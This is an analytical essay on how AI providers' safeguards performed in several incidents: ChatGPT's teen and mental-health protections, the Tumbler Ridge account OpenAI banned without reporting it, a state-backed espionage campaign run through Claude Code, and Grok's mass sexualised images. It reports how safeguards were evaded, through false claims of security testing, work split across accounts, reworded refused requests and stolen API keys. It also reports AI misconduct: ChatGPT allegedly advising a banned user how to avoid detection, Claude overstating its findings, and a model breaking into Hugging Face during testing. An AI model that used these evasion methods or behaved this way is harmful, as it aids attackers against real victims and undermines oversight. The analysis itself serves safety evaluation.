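OpenAI has since changed the model and added ways to act on what its software detects. It first worked on the model's training. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, it reports working with more than 170 mental-health experts and achieving a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. It had already acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

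Shortly after the Raines sued, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Routing is a system-level safeguard, because software outside the models selects which one replies. It can avoid a weakness in one model without retraining it, but only if the software detects that the conversation has become sensitive.

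ChatGPT can now also use safety summaries, short notes about earlier signs of risk, when it answers a later message. These notes supply the account-level "safety context" that the system cards describe. OpenAI found that the notes improved its measure of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes, which could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations.

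Percentage improvements like these are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 39% relative improvement could raise a model's rate of safe answers from 50% to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%. OpenAI also chose the test cases, which may be harder or easier than what people in distress write.

Tests of whole conversations are more informative than single questions about the weakness OpenAI admitted. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. A useful result would show how often the model gives an unsafe answer by the tenth, hundredth and five-hundredth message, because an average over all messages could hide a failure that comes only near the end. Even then, a scripted user may not reproduce how a lonely person and a chatbot come to talk to each other over several months.

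### Finding out who is young, and who should know

The remaining changes depend on knowing something about the user or having someone to contact. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections, launched on 18 August 2026. People get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* explains that the estimate draws on signals such as the topics a user discusses, the time of day and the age of the account. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimate can be wrong. When the software is unsure, OpenAI defaults to the safer version, so some adults will get restrictions meant for children.

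Age prediction would help a teenager who claimed to be 30. If the complaint is right about ChatGPT's memory, age prediction would have added little in Adam's case, because the system already had his age. On the parents' account, the larger problem was how the company used the information it had. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had historically specified one ideal behaviour for all users and had begun adding protections for users it knew were minors.

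Parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, let a parent set hours of use, turn off memory and receive a notification if the software detects signs of acute distress. These notifications are the clearest example of OpenAI attaching an action to a detector, but parents get them only if they create an account and link it to their child's. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers without a linked parent still get the teen version, but without parental notifications. On the day of the launch, Common Sense Media warned that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Parents who don't know their child confides in a chatbot may be the ones who most need an alert.

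*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature for adults. A user names a friend, relative or carer, whom OpenAI may notify if both its automated systems and its trained reviewers find a serious concern. OpenAI therefore now uses human review for some cases of self-harm. The feature protects only users who have someone they trust and who sign up, ideally before a crisis.

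### Testing the parental alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested the alerts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (7 October 2026), which is based on more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to parents' accounts, but none of the parents' accounts received an alert. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, though it found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

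In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), one tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about hurting herself. Another, on a different account, wrote for 30 minutes and said she needed a plan to end her life. The team also tried hour-long conversations, and still no alert came.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) counts the two alerts as successes. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Even if the count is accurate, two in 450 is a misleading success rate, because a good system might send one alert per conversation rather than one per message.

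The results from the new accounts are more useful. If the system had a 25% chance of alerting a parent in each of these conversations, there would be no alert in all twelve only about 3% of the time. This assumes that alerts fail independently across accounts, which they may not. A single fault in how new accounts link to a parent could stop every alert, and software that relies on a user's history has little data on an account made that week. We therefore can't estimate from this test how often an alert would reach the parent of a teenager who had used ChatGPT for a year. The test is still strong evidence that a parent who has just linked an account shouldn't take the lack of an alert as a sign that all is well.

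Such tests also matter for legal claims about what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against the company. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents, about products that were harmful. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued on similar grounds in June.

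The Raines have to connect ChatGPT's design to their son's death. The states mainly allege that OpenAI's products didn't do what the company promised, so an advertised parental alert that often failed to arrive could count against OpenAI even if no child was harmed.

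## Planned violence: the Tumbler Ridge account that was banned but not reported

OpenAI's safeguards against violence towards other people went further than those for self-harm, because trained staff read the flagged conversations and could refer a case to the police. In June 2025 the company's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, about 25 people were injured.

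### Flagged, reviewed and banned

About two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described how the company had handled the user's account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy. It did not identify "credible and imminent planning", which it required at the time for a referral to the police.

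According to The Next Web (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees read the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed that staff considered a referral.

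Survivors and victims' families allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators saw "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, also quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. Neither side disputes that OpenAI decided not to report the account.

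### Two decisions with different standards

A provider can decide on a ban by reading what a user has already typed, but to decide on a police referral it has to judge what the user may do next, somewhere it can't see. It can reasonably require stronger evidence before sending police to someone's door than before closing an account. But some cases will then be serious enough for a ban and not for a referral, and the Tumbler Ridge account was one of them.

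OpenAI now describes an extra stage for such cases. If reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, they pass the case to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria. The company has also changed its threshold for referral. The table draws on O'Leary's letter, an August 2025 policy summary that Mother Jones (2026) quotes, and OpenAI's April 2026 post on its approach to community safety.

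| Period | What OpenAI had to find | What it would then do |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | "Credible and imminent planning" | Refer the case to the police |
| August 2025 | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | "May refer it to law enforcement" |
| April 2026 | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others, even if the user never mentions a target, means or timing | Notify the police |

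The biggest change is that reviewers now assess risk and no longer need to see the outline of a plan, which people may work out elsewhere or keep to themselves.

OpenAI's published criterion still includes the word "imminent", which is an odd test for this kind of violence. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban, so no attack was imminent in June in the ordinary sense. Mother Jones also describes a boy in Finland who used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare a stabbing at his school. A reviewer who took the word literally would often refer such a person only in the last few days. OpenAI evidently reads it more loosely now, because O'Leary says the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. Outsiders therefore can't learn much from the published criterion about which accounts OpenAI would refer.

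O'Leary's statement is also easy to make after the event. A better check would be to mix the file with similar ones and give them all to reviewers who don't know which user went on to kill. If they referred this case but also half of the others, the new threshold would be much lower than it sounds.

She dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have loosened them before the attack. If so, a review of accounts it had recently banned for violence might have brought this one back up. Her letter mentions no such review, though a company that changes its threshold has good reason to do one.

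### The second account

OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. The company found that account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. An officer of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which is investigating the attack, confirmed that OpenAI contacted police after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

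O'Leary doesn't explain why the system failed. Providers generally link accounts through details such as an e-mail address, phone number, payment card or device. A provider that requires a close match misses people who change those details, but one that accepts a loose match can lock out a brother or classmate who shares the computer.

Threat assessors are familiar with this kind of evasion. One with decades of experience told Mother Jones that "subjects work around an account ban and keep going". Users also learn from a ban that the company has noticed them, and the company can no longer watch the account that worried it. If the company doesn't also report the user, a ban can cut off the only warning anyone was getting. A source in Canadian law enforcement suspected that OpenAI was limiting its own risk by cutting ties and leaving the person to use another chatbot.

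Press reports since September suggest that the safeguards in the model failed too. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises a later Mother Jones article, which does not describe its sources. According to that article, the user of the banned account had discussed attacking a well-known shopping mall, and ChatGPT then advised the user of the second account on how to avoid another flag. The article also says ChatGPT declined a request about attacking a college campus but answered after she reworded it. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covers another media report that ChatGPT helped with weapon accessories in the months before the shooting.

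OpenAI did not immediately respond to The Canadian Press about the September article, so these remain allegations. If they are true, the June conversations did name a target, and the doubt inside OpenAI was probably about whether the user meant it. The rewording would also resemble the softened requests that got past Gemma's refusals in Karne's tests. OpenAI's detection, which worked on the first account, would have missed much the same subject on the second.

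### What the police could have done

The local police already knew Van Rootselaar. Mother Jones reports that she had a history of suicidal thoughts, involuntary hospitalisation and drug abuse, and that officers visited in 2023 after she started a fire at home while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point the police took guns from the home and later returned them. Authorities say the attack involved different guns.

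Another report might have made a difference, even though the authorities had plenty of warnings and the attack still happened. The police did not have the chats, which would have been more useful to them, because they already had a reason to worry, than to OpenAI, which did not know the history.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pattern of conversation is 100 times as common among future attackers as among other people. A provider that knows only that one user in a million will attack someone should raise its estimate for a user who shows the pattern to about 1 in 10,000. If the local police already put that person's risk at 1 in 1,000, the same pattern should raise their estimate to about 1 in 11. The calculation treats the chats and the person's history as independent evidence, which is only partly true for an unwell teenager. Still, it shows why a company that decides on its own,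 from the text alone, will tend to underestimate the risk in the cases that matter most.

If police had received a report in June, they could have visited, spoken to her mother, sought a psychiatric assessment and checked for weapons. Canadian police can ask a justice for a warrant to seize weapons from someone who can't safely have them. But the effect of any of these steps would have had to last eight months, and the earlier seizure of guns had not lasted. A report would have given the police a real chance to prevent the attack, but the public evidence doesn't show that they would probably have succeeded.

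In other cases there is no time for a referral. A man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025 asked ChatGPT how to operate his gun about three minutes before the shooting began, and it told him. By then, only the model's training or a filter on its output could have prevented the answer. His earlier conversations had included suicidal thoughts and questions about how the courts treat school shooters, so account monitoring might have flagged him sooner.

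### How many false referrals a lower threshold would bring

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). That is about two a day, or one for every four million users if ChatGPT has 800 million. The company gave no earlier figure and did not say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to an arrest.

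If a lower threshold produced ten times as many referrals, police forces around the world would receive about 22 a day in total, which they could probably handle. The bigger concern is the effect on the people referred. If one in 100 of them would otherwise have attacked someone, officers would investigate 1,980 people a quarter who posed no such danger for a chance of stopping the 20 who did. Many people would accept that if police usually just talked to the person at their door, but they might not if police usually made an arrest.

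OpenAI could make a better estimate than this by counting the cases in its own files where at least one reviewer recommended a referral and the company declined. Even then, nobody could simply count the prevented attacks, because when officers visit someone and no attack follows, the person might never have attacked anyway.

To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested in June, so this referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. His lawyer denies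 his guilt and says investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. A provider that reports a conversation should send both sides of it, because without the replies a reader can't tell whether the user proposed an idea or went along with one.

OpenAI gave the figure in a post of 30 October, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, which announces the report but does not include it. The first edition is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans.

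The same post also describes responses that fall short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when a user appears fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. The alert is the only one of these measures that informs someone who can check the teenager's bedroom or lock up a gun.

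### Privacy and a duty to report

OpenAI says it is cautious about reporting because it wants to protect users' privacy and because an unnecessary police visit can distress a family. Michael German, a former FBI agent who works on civil liberties, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms", and that police have often mishandled the reports they received. People also talk to chatbots about violence because they write fiction, study history or are frightened by their own thoughts. Those who are frightened may stop talking to anyone if they expect a wrong phrase to bring the police.

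The case for a legal duty to report is that the company has too much at stake to decide by itself. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that "the only people looking at safety systems" are those who profit from them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national threshold for alerting the authorities, according to Fortune (2026). Eby called the apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

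Canadian authorities promised national reporting requirements after the attack. The Canadian Press reported in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) that British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government in September to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to alert the authorities when they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety, though it is less clear how this applies to a private chat with a model.

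Courts may create a duty to report before legislators do. The province is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Since the Tarasoff decision of 1976, California's courts have held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient threatens. Unlike a therapist, OpenAI's reviewers had never met the user, one of hundreds of millions, and had only text to judge from. German has doubts about monitoring but thinks AI companies should be liable when their products encourage harm. However, a company that faces lawsuits for staying silent and none for mistaken reports will report too much.

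If a company has to report only the threats it learns about, it has a reason not to look for them. More than nine million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their conversations from OpenAI. One threat assessor told Mother Jones that most of the half-dozen chatbot cases he had seen involved possible violence at work, and that they were discovered only because investigations were already under way. To catch cases like these, a law would have to require someone to monitor conversations as well as report threats, but employers buy these plans partly to keep their conversations from the provider.

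## Cyberattacks: the espionage campaign that used Claude Code

An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so the provider's logs record the attack and a ban takes away one of the attacker's tools. When ChatGPT gives someone dangerous advice, that person still has to act on it somewhere OpenAI can't see. In September 2025 Anthropic found a hacking group breaking into other organisations' networks with Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs on a user's computer. The main account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

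### About 30 targets and a handful of break-ins

Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The operators built software that split each attack into small jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, which used ordinary open-source security tools. They presented the work as legitimate. Once a person had chosen a target, Claude mapped its network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. When the code worked, Claude collected passwords, moved further into the network and sorted the data it found. According to Anthropic, people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for instance to approve a break-in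 or decide what to steal.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes checking its work. The operator accounted for at most a seventh of the working time in either example, but these figures leave out the time spent building the software around Claude. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part of the system.

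Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave a congressional hearing in December 2025 a preliminary estimate that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. His testimony, published in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), also describes the detection more fully than Anthropic's report does. An automated system alerted human investigators within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic runs several such systems, including classifiers for cyberattacks and rules for detecting known patterns in text or code. Over the next ten days, the investigators banned accounts as they found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

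### What outsiders could check

Investigators of a cyberattack usually publish indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruder. Anthropic's report has none, as Murray (2025) pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report gave defenders nothing to act on and described only off-the-shelf techniques. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Organisations outside that group still had no way to find out whether they were victims unless Anthropic contacted them.

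Other critics questioned how independently Claude had worked. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, found the 90% figure hard to accept. She said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing software and scripts could have been similarly efficient. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, asked how often people had to intervene and which tasks standard tools could have done as well. Anthropic itself reports that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

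These doubts are mostly about how much Claude added to what the group could already do, and they matter less for judging the safeguards. Mitrokotsa accepts that Claude scanned networks, wrote exploits and collected passwords under human supervision. Anthropic's safeguards should have prevented that, whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group would use an American model whose provider was likely to catch it, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted publicity. Graham testified that the group disguised its connections and spread its work over many accounts, which counts against this. He thinks the group probably chose Claude for its skill at programming and at working as an agent. The evidence that the group was Chinese includes its infrastructure, its choice of targets and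 its working hours, which followed the Chinese working day and national holidays. Klein said he could not disclose all the evidence, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

### Why each request could look harmless

Misuse of this kind is the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of a model. Their main example is phishing, in which an e-mail lures someone to a malicious web page or attachment. The e-mail may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model that writes it never sees the page. To stop the model from writing phishing e-mails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any e-mails. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in software that scans incoming mail. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images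 of children.

A request to list the programs running on a server poses the same difficulty, because a thief and a tester hired by the owner both need the list. Looking at several requests together helps only up to a point. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each step of an intrusion is twice as common among attackers as among other users. A user who has taken one step has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being an attacker, and a user who has taken twelve independent steps has a 29% chance. But a professional tester takes the same twelve steps with the owner's permission, and the model's provider doesn't have the contract that shows it.

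A provider can still notice when a claim of permission is implausible. Few testing firms would have contracts with some 30 companies and government agencies in several countries at once. The group spread the work across many accounts, which hid the range of targets that would have exposed it.

Counting dangerous techniques wouldn't have singled out the group either. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from a standard public catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic rated as low-risk used more than 30. The group still received the maximum risk score of 100, which Guru and colleagues attribute to the way it had Claude chain the techniques into a single operation. However, the score also accounts for the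 damage, so it partly reflects what Anthropic learned from its investigation, information that a filter wouldn't have had at the time.

The later stages of the campaign support the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that some interventions still make sense in the model. An agent has much more context than a model that writes one e-mail. In Anthropic's database example, Claude logged in with stolen passwords, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. A tester might copy a few records to prove a weakness is real, but has little reason to rank a client's secrets by their usefulness to a spy. Anthropic could train a model to stop at that point, whatever the user had said at the start, if enough of the operation reached the same copy of the model.

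So the argument that the model lacks context is strong for scanning a network but much weaker for stealing data from it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected monitoring to work better than refusals, because an analyst can judge a whole account from hundreds of queries and can sometimes point to a real attack as evidence of intent. Anthropic caught the group through monitoring, which detected the group's sustained activity after the individual requests had got through.

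### Stopping the campaign or shortening it

A safeguard had to act before the first successful break-in to stop the campaign, but it could shorten the campaign by acting at any time before the last one.

| Safeguard | What it had to go on | Could it have stopped the campaign? | Could it have shortened it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The tasks in one session and the operators' false explanation | Possibly, by refusing to exploit a flaw without evidence of permission | Yes, by refusing to continue once the work became theft |
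| Request classifier | One request or session | Unlikely during scanning, more likely once Claude was writing exploits | Yes, by blocking theft or alerting investigators |
| Rate limit | The number of requests from each account | No | Only by giving investigators more time |
| Account monitoring | Many sessions, and any accounts it could link | Only if it fired within hours | Yes, and it led to the bans |
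| Identity check | Documents and payment details | Only if the group failed it | Yes, by making banned accounts harder to replace |
| Warning the targets | The investigators' findings | No, since it came after detection | Yes, by helping victims remove the intruders |

Refusals hindered the group somewhat, because the operators had to disguise what they were doing. After the report came out, Murray asked Claude Code outright for a hacking program, and it refused. But a false explanation takes very little effort to write, and operators can reuse one that works.

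Anthropic's monitoring shortened the campaign, but outsiders cannot tell by how much. Anthropic has not published the dates of the successful intrusions, so all of them may have come before the first ban. Two weeks is a long time for such a campaign, because in Anthropic's example Claude needed at most four hours to find and exploit a flaw.

A ban also doesn't remove the attackers from networks they have already entered. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, and those teams may not have needed Claude. Only the affected organisations could shut the intruders out, so Anthropic's warnings to them may have prevented more harm than the bans did.

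Identity checks would have been a weak barrier on their own. A state-backed group can probably supply real people, real companies and working payment cards. But each new identity takes effort, so checks would have slowed the group in replacing accounts once Anthropic began closing them.

### What a rate limit could have done

At the peak of the campaign, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day. The difference is large enough to matter for rate limits. At two requests per second, 5,000 requests take about 42 minutes. No human hacker could work that fast, so software was sending the requests. But Claude Code normally works this way for honest customers too, and a programmer running several coding agents on a large project might well produce as many requests.

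A cap low enough to hinder the attackers would therefore have hindered those customers too, and attackers can weaken a cap by using more accounts. If an attack needs 20,000 requests and each account can make 100 an hour, one account would take 200 hours, but 20 accounts would take 10. Anthropic has not said how many accounts the group had or whether any of them reached a limit.

Even a cap that works may not reduce the harm. If a monitor raises an alarm only after 500 suspicious requests, halving the attacker's speed doubles the time to detection, and the attacker gets the same amount done. A cap is more useful when the delay comes from human investigation. Anthropic's investigators needed ten days to work out the extent of the operation. Slowing the suspect accounts during that time would have limited what the group could do, and would have been a less obvious sign than a ban that Anthropic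 had noticed.

### Deciding who gets the ability

Anthropic responded to the campaign by improving its cyber classifiers and working on earlier detection of autonomous attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI have since relied more on deciding who may use a model for security work. On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks individual requests for plainly prohibited work, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic sends riskier work with legitimate uses through its Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders continue that work.

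Verification addresses the weakness that the espionage group exploited. In 2025 the operators only had to say that they were security testers. A verified customer has to prove this before getting the looser safeguards, and a company can check the claim better than a model can during a conversation. However, proof that a customer is a real testing firm doesn't establish that the owner of a particular network hired it. A stricter scheme could require customers to prove that they control each system they test, or that its owner has agreed.

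Anthropic has also staged the release of its Mythos models. Under Project Glasswing, it studied the offensive abilities of its most capable model so that it could design safeguards before offering the model to the wider public. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic later put models of this class on general sale as Fable.

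Holding a model back gives defenders time to fix flaws, but they need a lot of it. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, cited figures from Verizon in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days to do it. Attackers can begin mass exploitation within a median of five days for flaws on the American government's list of those already being exploited. If a model finds flaws faster than before, a head start of a few weeks would end before many organisations had fixed their systems.

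OpenAI faced the same choice with GPT-6 Astra. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, the model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. "Critical" is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. At first, OpenAI gave only a few testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. The system card reports that the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read, had become substantially harder to monitor.

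Under trusted access, Astra already writes exploits for vetted defenders that it almost never writes for other customers. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI went further by introducing GPT-6 Cyber, a product for "aligned cybersecurity agents", about two weeks after publishing a post on access titled *Broad access through consistent standards*. Broad access benefits the many small organisations that need help with security, but it also gives attackers more approved accounts to try to steal. Vetting customers also doesn't protect against a provider's own models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it.

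### Campaigns that tested the new measures

Attackers have since found ways to use other people's accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist working alone attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month, using only stolen API keys, the passwords that a customer's software uses to reach the model. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

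Stolen keys undermine several safeguards at once. The provider has already checked the real customer's identity, each additional key has its own rate limit, and a ban falls on the victim of the theft. Monitoring can still detect unusual use, such as a marketing firm's key being used to probe government websites, but detection can be slow. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks, longer than GTG-1002 operated before Anthropic noticed it. In another attack, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

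Identity checks have proved vulnerable too. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used automated tools to get fake customers past identity checks at online marketplaces and currency exchanges. It also set up imitation verification pages that relayed everything to the real service. When a victim completed the real check, the group took over the verified session. Anthropic describes the group doing this to other companies, but the method could work against any provider that checks a customer once and then trusts the login.

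The same group made the most direct attempt to access a restricted model. It tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its API keys, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach an unreleased version of Claude. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed. This is some evidence that staged release can withstand a determined criminal group, though Anthropic could count only the attempts it discovered.

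Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during the period. That is encouraging, but Fable had been on sale for only about the last three months, and attackers had little need of a stronger model. All of the cyber operations in the report used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used them to build a system that checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote any that was detected until it no longer was. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe.

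Outsiders can check some of this better than they could in 2025. Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the later campaigns, and Microsoft had independently described how the Russian group infected hotel guests' devices through the wireless network.

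## Sexualised images of real people: Grok on X

A request to undress the woman in a photograph is much easier to judge than a request to scan a network, from which Claude could not tell whether the network's owner had agreed. In December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X made such undressing requests in huge numbers to Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI), and Grok posted the results on X.

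The company had public warning in May 2025, when 404 Media reported that Grok was removing women's clothes in images posted publicly on X. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind such images, cites the article. The number of sexualised images surged after 29 December, when X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026).

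### Three million images in eleven days

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January (The New York Times, 2026). In an AI-assisted count, it classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*). The same share of all 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period is about 3 million.

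The CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which scales up to about 23,000, or 0.5% of all the images and 0.8% of the sexualised ones. Because the estimate rests on only 101 images, chance alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging a person's age from an altered photograph could add further error.

The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who don't exist or adults who altered their own pictures, though consent makes no difference to the images of children.

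The New York Times made its own count by running two AI models over 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model identified women and the other judged whether the image was sexual, and staff checked a selection by hand. The Decoder reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. The CCDH's figure for women, almost 2 million in eleven days, is about 180,000 a day. The similar daily rates make the order of magnitude believable.

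A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people presented as women.

### What xAI had in place

xAI had published the system prompts that guide Grok. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) quotes Virginia's lawsuit against Musk's companies, which says the prompts told Grok to "assume good intent". They also said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage, and put few limits on sexual content.

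These instructions steered Grok towards complying. Assuming good intent is sensible for a chemistry question, because most people who ask are harmless and the answer injures nobody by itself. But the user's intent hardly matters in a request to remove a stranger's clothes from a picture, because the resulting image itself harms the person shown.

xAI also had terms of service. In November 2026 the company said that people who generated such material had broken those terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", as Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports. Virginia alleges that the companies had "stripped out industry-standard safeguards". Both could be partly right. Some users did trade jailbreaks, and the company may have had stronger protections against explicit images of children than against bikini pictures of adults.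 But 3 million sexualised images in eleven days is far more than a few skilled attackers would produce, so most users probably had little to circumvent.

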